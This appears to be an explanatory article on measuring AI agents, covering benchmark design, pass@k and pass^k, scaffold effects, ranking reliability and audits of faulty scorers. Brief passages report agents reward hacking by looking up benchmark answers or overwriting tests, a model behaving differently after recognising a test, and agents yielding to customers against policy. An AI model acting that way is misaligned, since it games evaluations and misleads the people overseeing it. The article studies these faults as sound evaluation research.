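# Measuring the performance of AI agents and forecasting their impact

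## What it means to measure an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal over many steps, taking actions and adjusting to their results. Nearly all current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Software connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's records. People use agents to fix software, answer customers, look things up and prepare documents, often with little supervision.

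Developers measure AI agents to compare a new version with the last one, companies to decide which work to hand over, government institutes to look for dangerous skills, and forecasters to extend past results into the future. Most of them start from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks in a controlled setting with rules for scoring. Almost all of them want to know about agents outside that setting, so a recurring question is how far a score in one setting predicts what happens in another.

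### One task from start to finish

On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. The scaffold, often called the harness, is the software that lets the model act. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. The harness selects the text the model receives at each step, carries out the actions the model requests, and ends the run. Under this definition, tools are part of the harness, because a model can use a search engine only if the harness describes the search engine to it, runs the query and passes back the results.

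*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service. The environment, meaning the setting in which the agent acts, is an invented online shop with a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never receives. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent gets the shop's policy and fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so Davis cannot do both.

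The run starts when she writes her request. The scaffold sends it to the model with the policy and the list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, such as one to look up the order, and the scaffold executes the call and returns the result. After some rounds, the agent should have found that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, told her so, and issued the return. The scorer then compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two figures. The run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could break the shop's policy by issuing the return without asking Davis to confirm and still score 1.

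A scorer can be a program, a language model or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes programs as quick and repeatable but liable to reject good answers that take an unexpected form. Language models handle open-ended work better, but their scores vary and people have to check them. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one airline task as written, even though it found a loophole in the policy that left the customer better off.

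Question-answering tests are simpler than agent tests because each question has one prompt, one response and usually one answer key. An agent may take thousands of steps, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and there are often several good ways to finish a task. Long runs also cost money. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks. That is a little under $2 a run, but repeating every task many times becomes expensive. The environment also changes. Websites add pop-ups, and during their project a change to OpenAI's programming interface broke several scaffolds at once.

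### Once in k tries, or every time

The success rate is the share of tries that the scorer passes, averaged over tasks. When τ-bench appeared in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of tries in its simulated shop and about 35% in its simulated airline. The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and the success rate alone does not show how often this happens.

Evaluators therefore use two further measures. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Yao and colleagues added pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Over three tries, an agent with p = 75% succeeds at least once 98% of the time and every time 42% of the time. Over eight tries, it succeeds at least once 99.998% of the time and every time about 10%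 of the time.

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass^k by running each task n times, counting the c successes, and calculating the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. That share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate for pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which gives 98% for pass@2. Evaluators then average each estimate over all the tasks.

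Agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability, depending on how their successes are spread across tasks. If an agent always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, its success rate, pass^8 and pass@8 are all 75%. Real agents fall between this case and an agent with the same chance of success on every task. With a 61% chance of solving each shop task, GPT-4o would have had a pass^8 of about 2%. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%, so GPT-4o must have been almost certain to solve a fair number of the tasks. Raising an average success rate to the eighth power therefore gives a pessimistic estimate of reliability.

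Which measure to prefer depends on the use. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run ten attempts and recognise the good one, while pass^k suits a shop with one chance per customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others, which may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unattended. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Even recent models often failed to repeat their successes. A combined measure of reliability (consistency, robustness to small changes, and how well the agents' stated confidence matched their results) rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose a good deal. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks with one scaffold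 each are limited evidence, and reliability did improve moderately on the more structured benchmark.

### What a score is a score of

Benchmark results usually appear under a model's name, but they measure the model and its scaffold together. They also depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Anthropic then found, among other faults, that the scorer marked "96.12" wrong because the listed answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

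That case combines a bad scorer with weak elicitation, but scaffold and effort can change scores a great deal by themselves. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software repair tasks with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with one scaffold and 55.4% with another on a harder set.

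By contrast, Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, swapped coding scaffolds under the same model and found performance gaps of 0 to 8 percentage points, all but the largest of which could have been due to chance. However, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Perhaps all their scaffolds were good enough. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that a model performs nearly as well with a minimal scaffold and well-chosen commands as with an elaborate scaffold. It also reports that GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% under different scaffolds, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Stronger models may depend less on their scaffolds, but this is weak evidence because the Claude range combines two models.

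Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, split the variation in scores on 22 benchmarks into parts due to the model, the scaffold, the tasks and their combinations. Their reliability coefficient is the variance from real differences between the things ranked, divided by that variance plus the variance from irrelevant causes that can change the order. A value of 1 would mean a perfectly dependable ranking. The coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. Even an infinite supply of similar tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most about 0.10, because the uncertainty comes from having tried so few scaffolds. A leaderboard is therefore a decent guide to which complete system did better on that kind of task, but it can be a poor guide to which underlying model is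 better.

Agents' absolute scores are less reliable than their rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tried to predict full benchmark results from a selection of tasks. In some cases on a web-browsing benchmark, the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average, yet the order of the agents stayed almost the same. Deciding whether an agent is good enough for a job, or projecting when it will be, requires the less reliable absolute score.

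A score can also be a poor guide to ability when a test is saturated or its tasks are too short. A test is saturated when the best agents solve nearly all of it, so it no longer separates them. Near the top, a large improvement in ability raises the score only slightly. Anthropic reports that results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, rose from 40% to above 80% within a year. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its short tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer work.

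Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), list such cheating among the new difficulties with agents, because an agent can cheat with the same tools it needs for the task.

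### From score to impact

Suppose a retailer reads that an agent passed 90% of the tasks in a simulated shop and concludes that the agent will cut the cost of customer service. This conclusion depends on four inferences, each requiring an assumption that the score cannot justify: from the score to an ability, from the ability to performance in real use, from that performance to adoption, and from adoption to an effect on the firm's output or on society.

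Inferring an agent's ability from its score assumes that the tasks are sound, that the scorer is right, and that the agent had a fair chance and did not cheat. It also assumes construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a school mathematics contest that forbids calculators. The contest uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's result would not predict how it handles large numbers, where language models struggle. For the same paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers presenting them offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The reviewed papers date from 2018 to 2024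 and cover far more than agents, so these figures describe general practice in the field, not any particular agent benchmark.

Errors at this link can run in either direction. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the run logs from τ-bench's airline simulation and judged 25 of its 50 tasks faulty. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents (the rate at which an agent passes a task five times in a row) from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents almost never did this on the faulty tasks.

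Inferring an agent's performance in real use from its measured ability requires assuming that real tasks and conditions resemble the tested ones. Predictive validity is the degree to which results on a test predict results outside it. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) proposes ranking agents by predictive validity, using the correlation between an agent's rank inside the test and its rank outside. Kirgis and colleagues show why a plain average may mislead. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but when simulated customers pressed for refunds or upgrades that the policy forbade, GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. An airline with insistent customers would have seen very different performance from the two agents. Validity in this sense is a property of the claim drawn from a score, as *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) also treats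 it. For example, a τ-bench result can be good evidence that an agent follows a written policy but poor evidence that it could replace the service desk.

People will adopt an agent only if they find it worth the price, the work of checking its output and the blame for its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability, because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. A success rate measures only how often errors occur, and how easily someone can catch them may matter as much.

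Anyone who infers an agent's effect on output or society from its adoption assumes that its gains are not lost elsewhere, for instance to checking or waiting for approval, and that somebody knows what would have happened without it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "temporal collapse" for the common mistake of treating good short-term performance, or performance with AI at hand, as a lasting gain in ability. For example, a service desk that closes cases faster has gained little if the same customers write back a week later.

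No single method covers the whole chain. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice on draft guidance, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose of evaluation and recommends them mainly where time, expertise or money is short. Anthropic notes that automated tests are easy to repeat and harm no customers, but give false confidence when they do not match real use. Monitoring a live system shows what agents do with real customers, but provides no answer key for grading them. Experiments that give different users different versions measure outcomes, but they take days or weeks and cover only changes that a company has already released.

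## Test environments with automatic scoring

In an automatically scored environment, every agent starts from the same state, and a program checks the result, such as edited code, a changed database or a bank balance. The program usually doesn't check the steps the agent took. Environments differ in their tasks and in how strict the check is, and both affect how much a score can predict.

### Code repositories and command lines

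SWE-bench (Jimenez et al., 2023) has 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request that the project's programmers resolved by changing the code and adding tests. The agent gets the report or request and the code from just before that change, but not the tests. After the agent finishes, the scorer runs the tests that failed before the programmers' change and passed after it, along with tests that passed both times. The agent's code has to pass all of them, so a change that fixes the bug but breaks something else they cover scores 0. In 2024, OpenAI had programmers screen the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. Even on these tasks, a project's maintainers might reject code that passes the tests.

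Terminal-Bench covers work at the command line, where people control a computer by typing commands. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computing environment), tests, and a reference solution that shows the task is possible. Version 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) counts 16 categories, including security, scientific computing and games. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in such benchmarks often differ from developers' real work, so a high score may be poor evidence of competence at routine jobs.

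### Websites and desktops

WebArena (Zhou et al., 2023) provides working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system. The copies stay the same for every agent, unlike real websites, which change from week to week. The 812 tasks include answering questions, such as which product sold best in a given year, and making changes, such as publishing a forum post. The scorer compares the agent's answers with reference answers and inspects the site afterwards to check changes. Online Mind2Web instead has 300 tasks on live websites. This is closer to real use, but a site can change between one agent's run and the next.

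OSWorld (Xie and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks on a virtual computer with ordinary programs for spreadsheets, email, images and browsing. The agent receives screenshots and returns mouse movements and keystrokes. Each task has a script that prepares the files and another that checks the outcome, for example by comparing the cells of a saved spreadsheet with the correct ones. OSWorld-Verified is a later version with repaired tasks.

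### Simulated customers, colleagues and a business

τ-bench scores an agent by checking a shop's or airline's database after the agent talks with a simulated customer. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds a telephone company whose customers have their own tools. Only the customer can change the phone's settings, so the agent has to talk the customer through the repair.

TheAgentCompany (Xu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm, with internal sites for code, documents, project plans and chat. Language models play the colleagues, who often hold information that the agent needs. The 175 tasks range from programming to finance and personnel work. Each task has several checkpoints worth points. An agent that earns every point scores 100%. Otherwise, its score is half the percentage of points it earned, so three points out of four give 37.5%. Incomplete tasks are marked down this way because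 half-finished work is often of little use to an employer.

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, the agent runs a simulated vending machine business, finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. It is scored on the money it makes, not on completing a list of tasks or reaching a correct final state. In the original 2025 version, the agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with about $2,200 on average, but every model had some runs in which it forgot orders or misread delivery dates and never recovered.

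An agent may earn a low profit on a business benchmark partly because it recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the disappointing run of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of November 2026. The model recognised the benchmark and treated supplier failures and customer complaints as traps. It placed small orders without bulk discounts and paid 40% more for its goods. Poor negotiation and trouble with memory also contributed to the result. If an agent acts more cautiously because it recognises a test, its profit there is a poor guide to its profit elsewhere.

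### Rising scores and harder versions

Scores on most of these environments have risen steeply. The table compares the best result in each benchmark's first paper with a later result. The 2026 scores in the last column come from R&D World (2026), except those for the newest versions of Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, which come from Mowshowitz. OpenAI published the later scores for WebArena and τ²-bench.

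| Environment | Best score in the first paper | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2% (2023) | 95.5% on Verified (June 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench | under 65% on version 2.0 (January 2026) | 88.0% on version 2.1 (June 2026); 67.6% on version 4.0 (November 2026) |
| WebArena | 14% (2023) | 58% (January 2025) |
| OSWorld | 12% (2024) | 85.4% on Verified (2026); 55% on version 2.1, strict scoring (November 2026) |
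| τ-bench | 61% shop, 35% airline (2024) | 98.7% on τ²-bench's telephone tasks (December 2025) |
| TheAgentCompany | 24% (2024) | 30% (2025) |

The later results for WebArena and TheAgentCompany come from models much less capable than those of late 2026. People solved about 78% of the original WebArena tasks and 72% of the original OSWorld tasks. SWE-bench Verified is close to saturation. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) gives the best score in December 2025 as 80.9%, and half a year later fewer than 5% of the tasks remained unsolved.

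As agents improve, benchmark developers publish harder versions under the same name. TechSpot reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 84.3% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 42% of version 4.0. Plotting Terminal-Bench scores over time without checking the version would therefore make agents appear to be getting worse. Scores also depend heavily on the scoring rule. On OSWorld 2.1, Fable 5.2 earned 89% when unfinished tasks received partial credit and 55% when they received none. The higher score suggests that the agent nearly always completes most of a task, but the lower one is more useful for deciding whether to let it work unsupervised.

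Some scores measure a product rather than a model alone. Digital Applied (2026) notes that in 20.9% of Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a safety filter stopped the model and passed the task to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, scored 88.0%.

### How far results carry over

Evaluators often compare environments using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two rankings of the same agents agree. It is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. In the Exgentic study, Bandel and colleagues (2026) compared rankings across six varied benchmarks. Patel and colleagues report that the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 10% at the low end of this range and 72%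 at the high end. For a buyer, an agent's rank in one environment can therefore be a good guide to its rank in another or not much better than a guess, depending on the pair. Bandel and colleagues conclude that current agent designs suit particular kinds of tasks and do not generalise robustly.

The ranking of the leading models of November 2026 depends on the benchmark. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 61.2% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, the lowest of three models, behind GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. On AutomationBench, which consists of business workflows, Gemini came first with 53.9%, compared with 41.4% for Astra.

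Similarity between the tasks probably explains much of the range. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of the visual understanding that agents need, includes a set of spatial planning tasks. These tasks ranked 12 models in nearly the same order as an interactive test of physical tasks did (correlation 0.895). AgentVQA as a whole correlated less strongly with three general tests of charts, science and visual reasoning (0.44 to 0.67). The 0.895 comes from one well-matched pair of tests and few models, so it is better treated as a favorable case than as a typical value.

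Even within one environment, rankings can fail to hold on new tasks. Patel and colleagues describe a competition with 149 teams that ranked entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. For planning, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams, and scores fell by 11.3 points on average. For execution, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams. With so few teams, the true value could be between about −0.64 and 0.45, so the execution result is only suggestive. But teams that tune their agents on public tasks can climb the public ranking without improving on other tasks.

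Combining benchmarks helps predict how models will rank on other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimated the part of each model's performance that recurred across nine benchmarks, adjusting for the scaffolds used, and used it to predict rankings on four others. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, where (τ + 1)/2 is the chance that two randomly chosen models appear in the right order. A plain average of the nine scores gave a mean τ of 0.463, or 73% of pairs in the right order. The adjusted estimate gave 0.789, or 89%. Three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, and all four were with other benchmarks, so the result is evidence that scores carry over between tests but little evidence about performance in workplaces.

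### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Environments are difficult to compare when every developer uses a different scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues chose nine benchmarks for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of the models in their study with the same scaffold. The nine include Online Mind2Web, τ-bench's airline tasks, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, and CORE-Bench Hard. They ran nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, some of them at two levels of reasoning effort (how much text a model may write to itself before acting). Spreading the 21,730 runs over hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours. The models date from 2025 or before, so the absolute scores are out of date, but the comparisons remain useful.

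HAL records the cost of every run alongside its accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues use both to find the Pareto frontier, the agents with the best accuracy available at their price. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on it. The most expensive run was on it for only one of nine benchmarks, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Cost rankings go out of date quickly because prices change. OpenAI's o3, for example, became 80% cheaper after its release. Counting tokens avoids that problem but can give different results. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks and on the dollar frontier for one.

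Higher reasoning effort did not reliably help either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, it left accuracy the same or lowered it. Similarly, Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench at high rather than maximum effort.

The effect of the scaffold depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 for the whole benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, and their accuracy differed by two points. Kapoor and colleagues also built a generalist scaffold for several benchmarks. Scaffolds made for a single benchmark outperformed the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on the SWE-bench tasks, although the generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. A company that deploys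 a general-purpose agent may therefore get worse performance than the published score suggests, because that score often comes from a scaffold built for the benchmark.

Kapoor and colleagues found problems in the run logs that could not be seen from the scores. They used Docent, a tool in which language models search transcripts for specified behaviour, on 1,634 runs from three benchmarks, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. On two of the benchmarks, nearly every run, including the successful ones, contained at least one failed tool call. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so the environment or scaffold may have caused some of those failures. On CORE-Bench and AssistantBench, which covers web research, more than 60% of the failed tasks ended with an answer that broke an explicit instruction. In those cases, the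 agent may have been able to do the work but not to present the result correctly.

Agents that checked their own work, for example by writing tests, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Part of this correlation may arise because easy tasks leave an agent more room for checking. Some agents took harmful actions, such as booking flights with the wrong credit card. Web benchmarks don't distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones. An agent that leaks a user's card details online gets the same score of 0 as one that declines to answer. Kapoor and colleagues also found from the logs that a τ-bench scaffold's built-in examples included actual test tasks, and they discarded its results after paying for the runs.

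### Models in their makers' own scaffolds

HAL's data allowed Hardy and colleagues to estimate how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, although both estimates are uncertain. Their formula for the reliability of a ranking of models shows why extra tasks help so little:

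reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

Here t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, V(model × task) is the variance due to some models suiting some tasks, and V(model × scaffold) is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds. As t grows, the terms divided by t shrink towards zero, but V(model × scaffold)/s doesn't change. On Online Mind2Web, unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

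A model may perform best in its own developer's scaffold. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long jobs. The benchmark has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, and a scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average. In one scenario, the agent builds a board game and extends it in five stages. Programs or language models grade each result against a list of criteria, and a simulated user tells the agent which criteria it missed. Li and colleagues ran six models on ten of the scenarios, using their own scaffold and those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The scores are percentages.

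| Model (maker) | AgencyBench scaffold | Anthropic scaffold | OpenAI scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 (MiniMax) | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 (Zhipu) | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

The table shows that the choice of scaffold can change which model comes first. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's scaffold and moved from second place to a clear first. Li and colleagues call this a home-field advantage, but there is little evidence that models generally do better in their own developer's scaffold. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's scaffold, which could easily be chance with ten scenarios. Anthropic's scaffold also raised two models from other companies by 8.6 and 10.6 points.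 Li and colleagues suggest that those models may have been trained specifically for it, but the scaffold may simply work well with many models.

The choice of scaffold may also affect published scores. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 tasks (58%) from Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the benchmark's reference scaffold. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on version 2.1 with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, according to R&D World. The scaffold may account for only part of the gap, because the tasks were not the same and 36 is a small sample.

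### The price of a precise score

Chance alone can move a score by several percentage points. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Roughly one run in three would miss the true rate by more than 7 points. With 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2 points. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Repeating the same tasks reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but the score still depends on which tasks are in the test.

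Running these tests can be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* finds that, in the HAL data, one pass through the 50 SWE-bench tasks cost a median of $163 and a maximum of $1,600. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Newer models can cost more to test. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, a full run of the ten evaluations behind one widely used index cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with its predecessor, and Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher.

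A model that costs much more can be only slightly more accurate. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Fable 5 scored 70.5% on a coding benchmark at $17.32 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23. Nobody can tell whether that half-point difference is a real lead without knowing the margin of error. Digital Applied points out that Anthropic averages its own scores over five trials but takes competitors' scores from their publications. Tables comparing companies therefore usually mix scaffolds and levels of effort.

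One way to reduce testing is to drop tasks that nearly every agent solves or nearly every agent fails, since they reveal little about an agent's ability. In a standard statistical model of tests, the information that one attempt gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving the task. This product is 0.25 for a task that half of agents solve, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and under 0.05 at 95%. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* therefore keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44–70% of the tasks, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of about 0.94 with rankings from the full benchmarks. Random selections of the same size did nearly as well on some benchmarks, but an unlucky draw could lower the correlation to 0.54. Choosing the hardest tasks worked worst, because agents can't be ranked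 on tasks they all fail.

Hardy and colleagues propose saving money by spreading tasks over more benchmarks. They project that, for the same number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Running about 14 tasks from each of HAL's nine benchmarks would cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set, and would still give a reliability of about 0.71.

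Fewer tasks can be dropped if the aim is an absolute score. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) examined a company's agent using a suite of about 520 tasks. A method that accounts for each task's difficulty estimated the pass rate on the full suite with an average error of 8.7 percentage points using 10 tasks, 4.0 using 50 and 2.8 using 100. An error of 3 points is small enough to spot a serious fault in a new version but too large to confirm a small improvement.

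Choosing a reduced set also requires first running some agents on every task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends doing this with at least five to ten agents. The method fails on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where only four of 65 tasks were of middling difficulty. A sudden improvement in agents can also make the selection out of date, because tasks of middling difficulty become easy. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the score rose from 42% with Fable 5 to 67.6% with Fable 5.2, released five months later, so tasks chosen to separate agents similar to Fable 5 would probably need replacing for Fable 5.2.

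## Audits of agent benchmarks

A margin of error accounts for luck, but not for faults in the test. An agent can pass a task without doing it, or do it and still fail. Researchers have begun to audit benchmarks, and the faults they report fall into four groups: broken tasks or scorers, training data that contains the answers, reward hacking, and models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

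### Broken tasks and scorers

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting a pass. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the scorer passes a result if and only if the agent did the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers both conditions and how developers report results. Its items include starting every run from a clean state, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, and comparing a language-model scorer with human judges.

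They then applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, giving each one a point for every item it satisfied. Seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. They also measured how much some of the faults could distort scores.

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | up to 38 points too high |
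| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the tests | up to 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests cover too few kinds of input | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked language-model scorer | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

In τ-bench's airline simulation, 38% of the tasks involve requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The database should be unchanged at the end of these tasks, so an agent that returns only empty messages passes all of them. This agent scores 38%, higher than the 35% GPT-4o scored when the benchmark was released. These tasks can still identify agents that give in to customers, but a score around 38% is not evidence of any capability.

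Small faults in a benchmark can matter a lot when the leading agents have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix because the tests missed some cases. According to the same work, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

Zhu and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks for their popularity and variety, so the results can't be generalized to all agent benchmarks. Developers have since repaired some of the ten, including OSWorld. The checklist seems most useful before release. It helped the developers of CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, find that the scorer accepted signs of an attack without checking that the attack had worked. Fixing this and a second fault removed a 33-percentage-point overestimate of performance. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) assesses its own benchmark against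 the checklist and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap.

The checklist has no item for the simulated tools. When an agent tops up a customer's mobile data in a simulated phone company, a small program has to check the line, add the data and bill the customer, and the scorer relies on it doing so correctly. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether such tools work as described in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* They turned each tool's description into an executable contract, a list of what the tool should do that a program can check, then ran the tool and compared the data before and after. Among 34 tools in four benchmarks, they confirmed seven tool defects and one fault in a scorer. They found nearly all of these by reading the code. Their automatic checker mostly confirmed defects they had already found, and it missed most of the defects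 they planted to test it.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's electronic records. When an agent submits a change to a patient's record, the tool replies that the change was made but leaves the record unchanged. The scorer accepts this reply as evidence of the change. The MedAgentBench paper describes this shortcut, but the agent is not told about it. The 12 models tested in the paper succeeded on between 0% and 71% of these tasks. Those figures measure how often a model wrote the right request, but not whether it would notice that a record had not changed.

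A defective tool doesn't always produce a wrong score. In τ²-bench's simulated phone company, the tool for adding data works on suspended lines, although its description says the line must be active. The scorer checks data that this defect could affect in 1,135 of 2,285 tasks, but none of the reference solutions for those tasks uses the tool on a suspended line. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore constructed a run that did so for each of 1,120 tasks. The scorer passed every run with the defective tool and failed every run after they repaired it. This shows that the scorer can reward the wrong action, but nobody has measured how often real agents take it.

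### Answers in the training data

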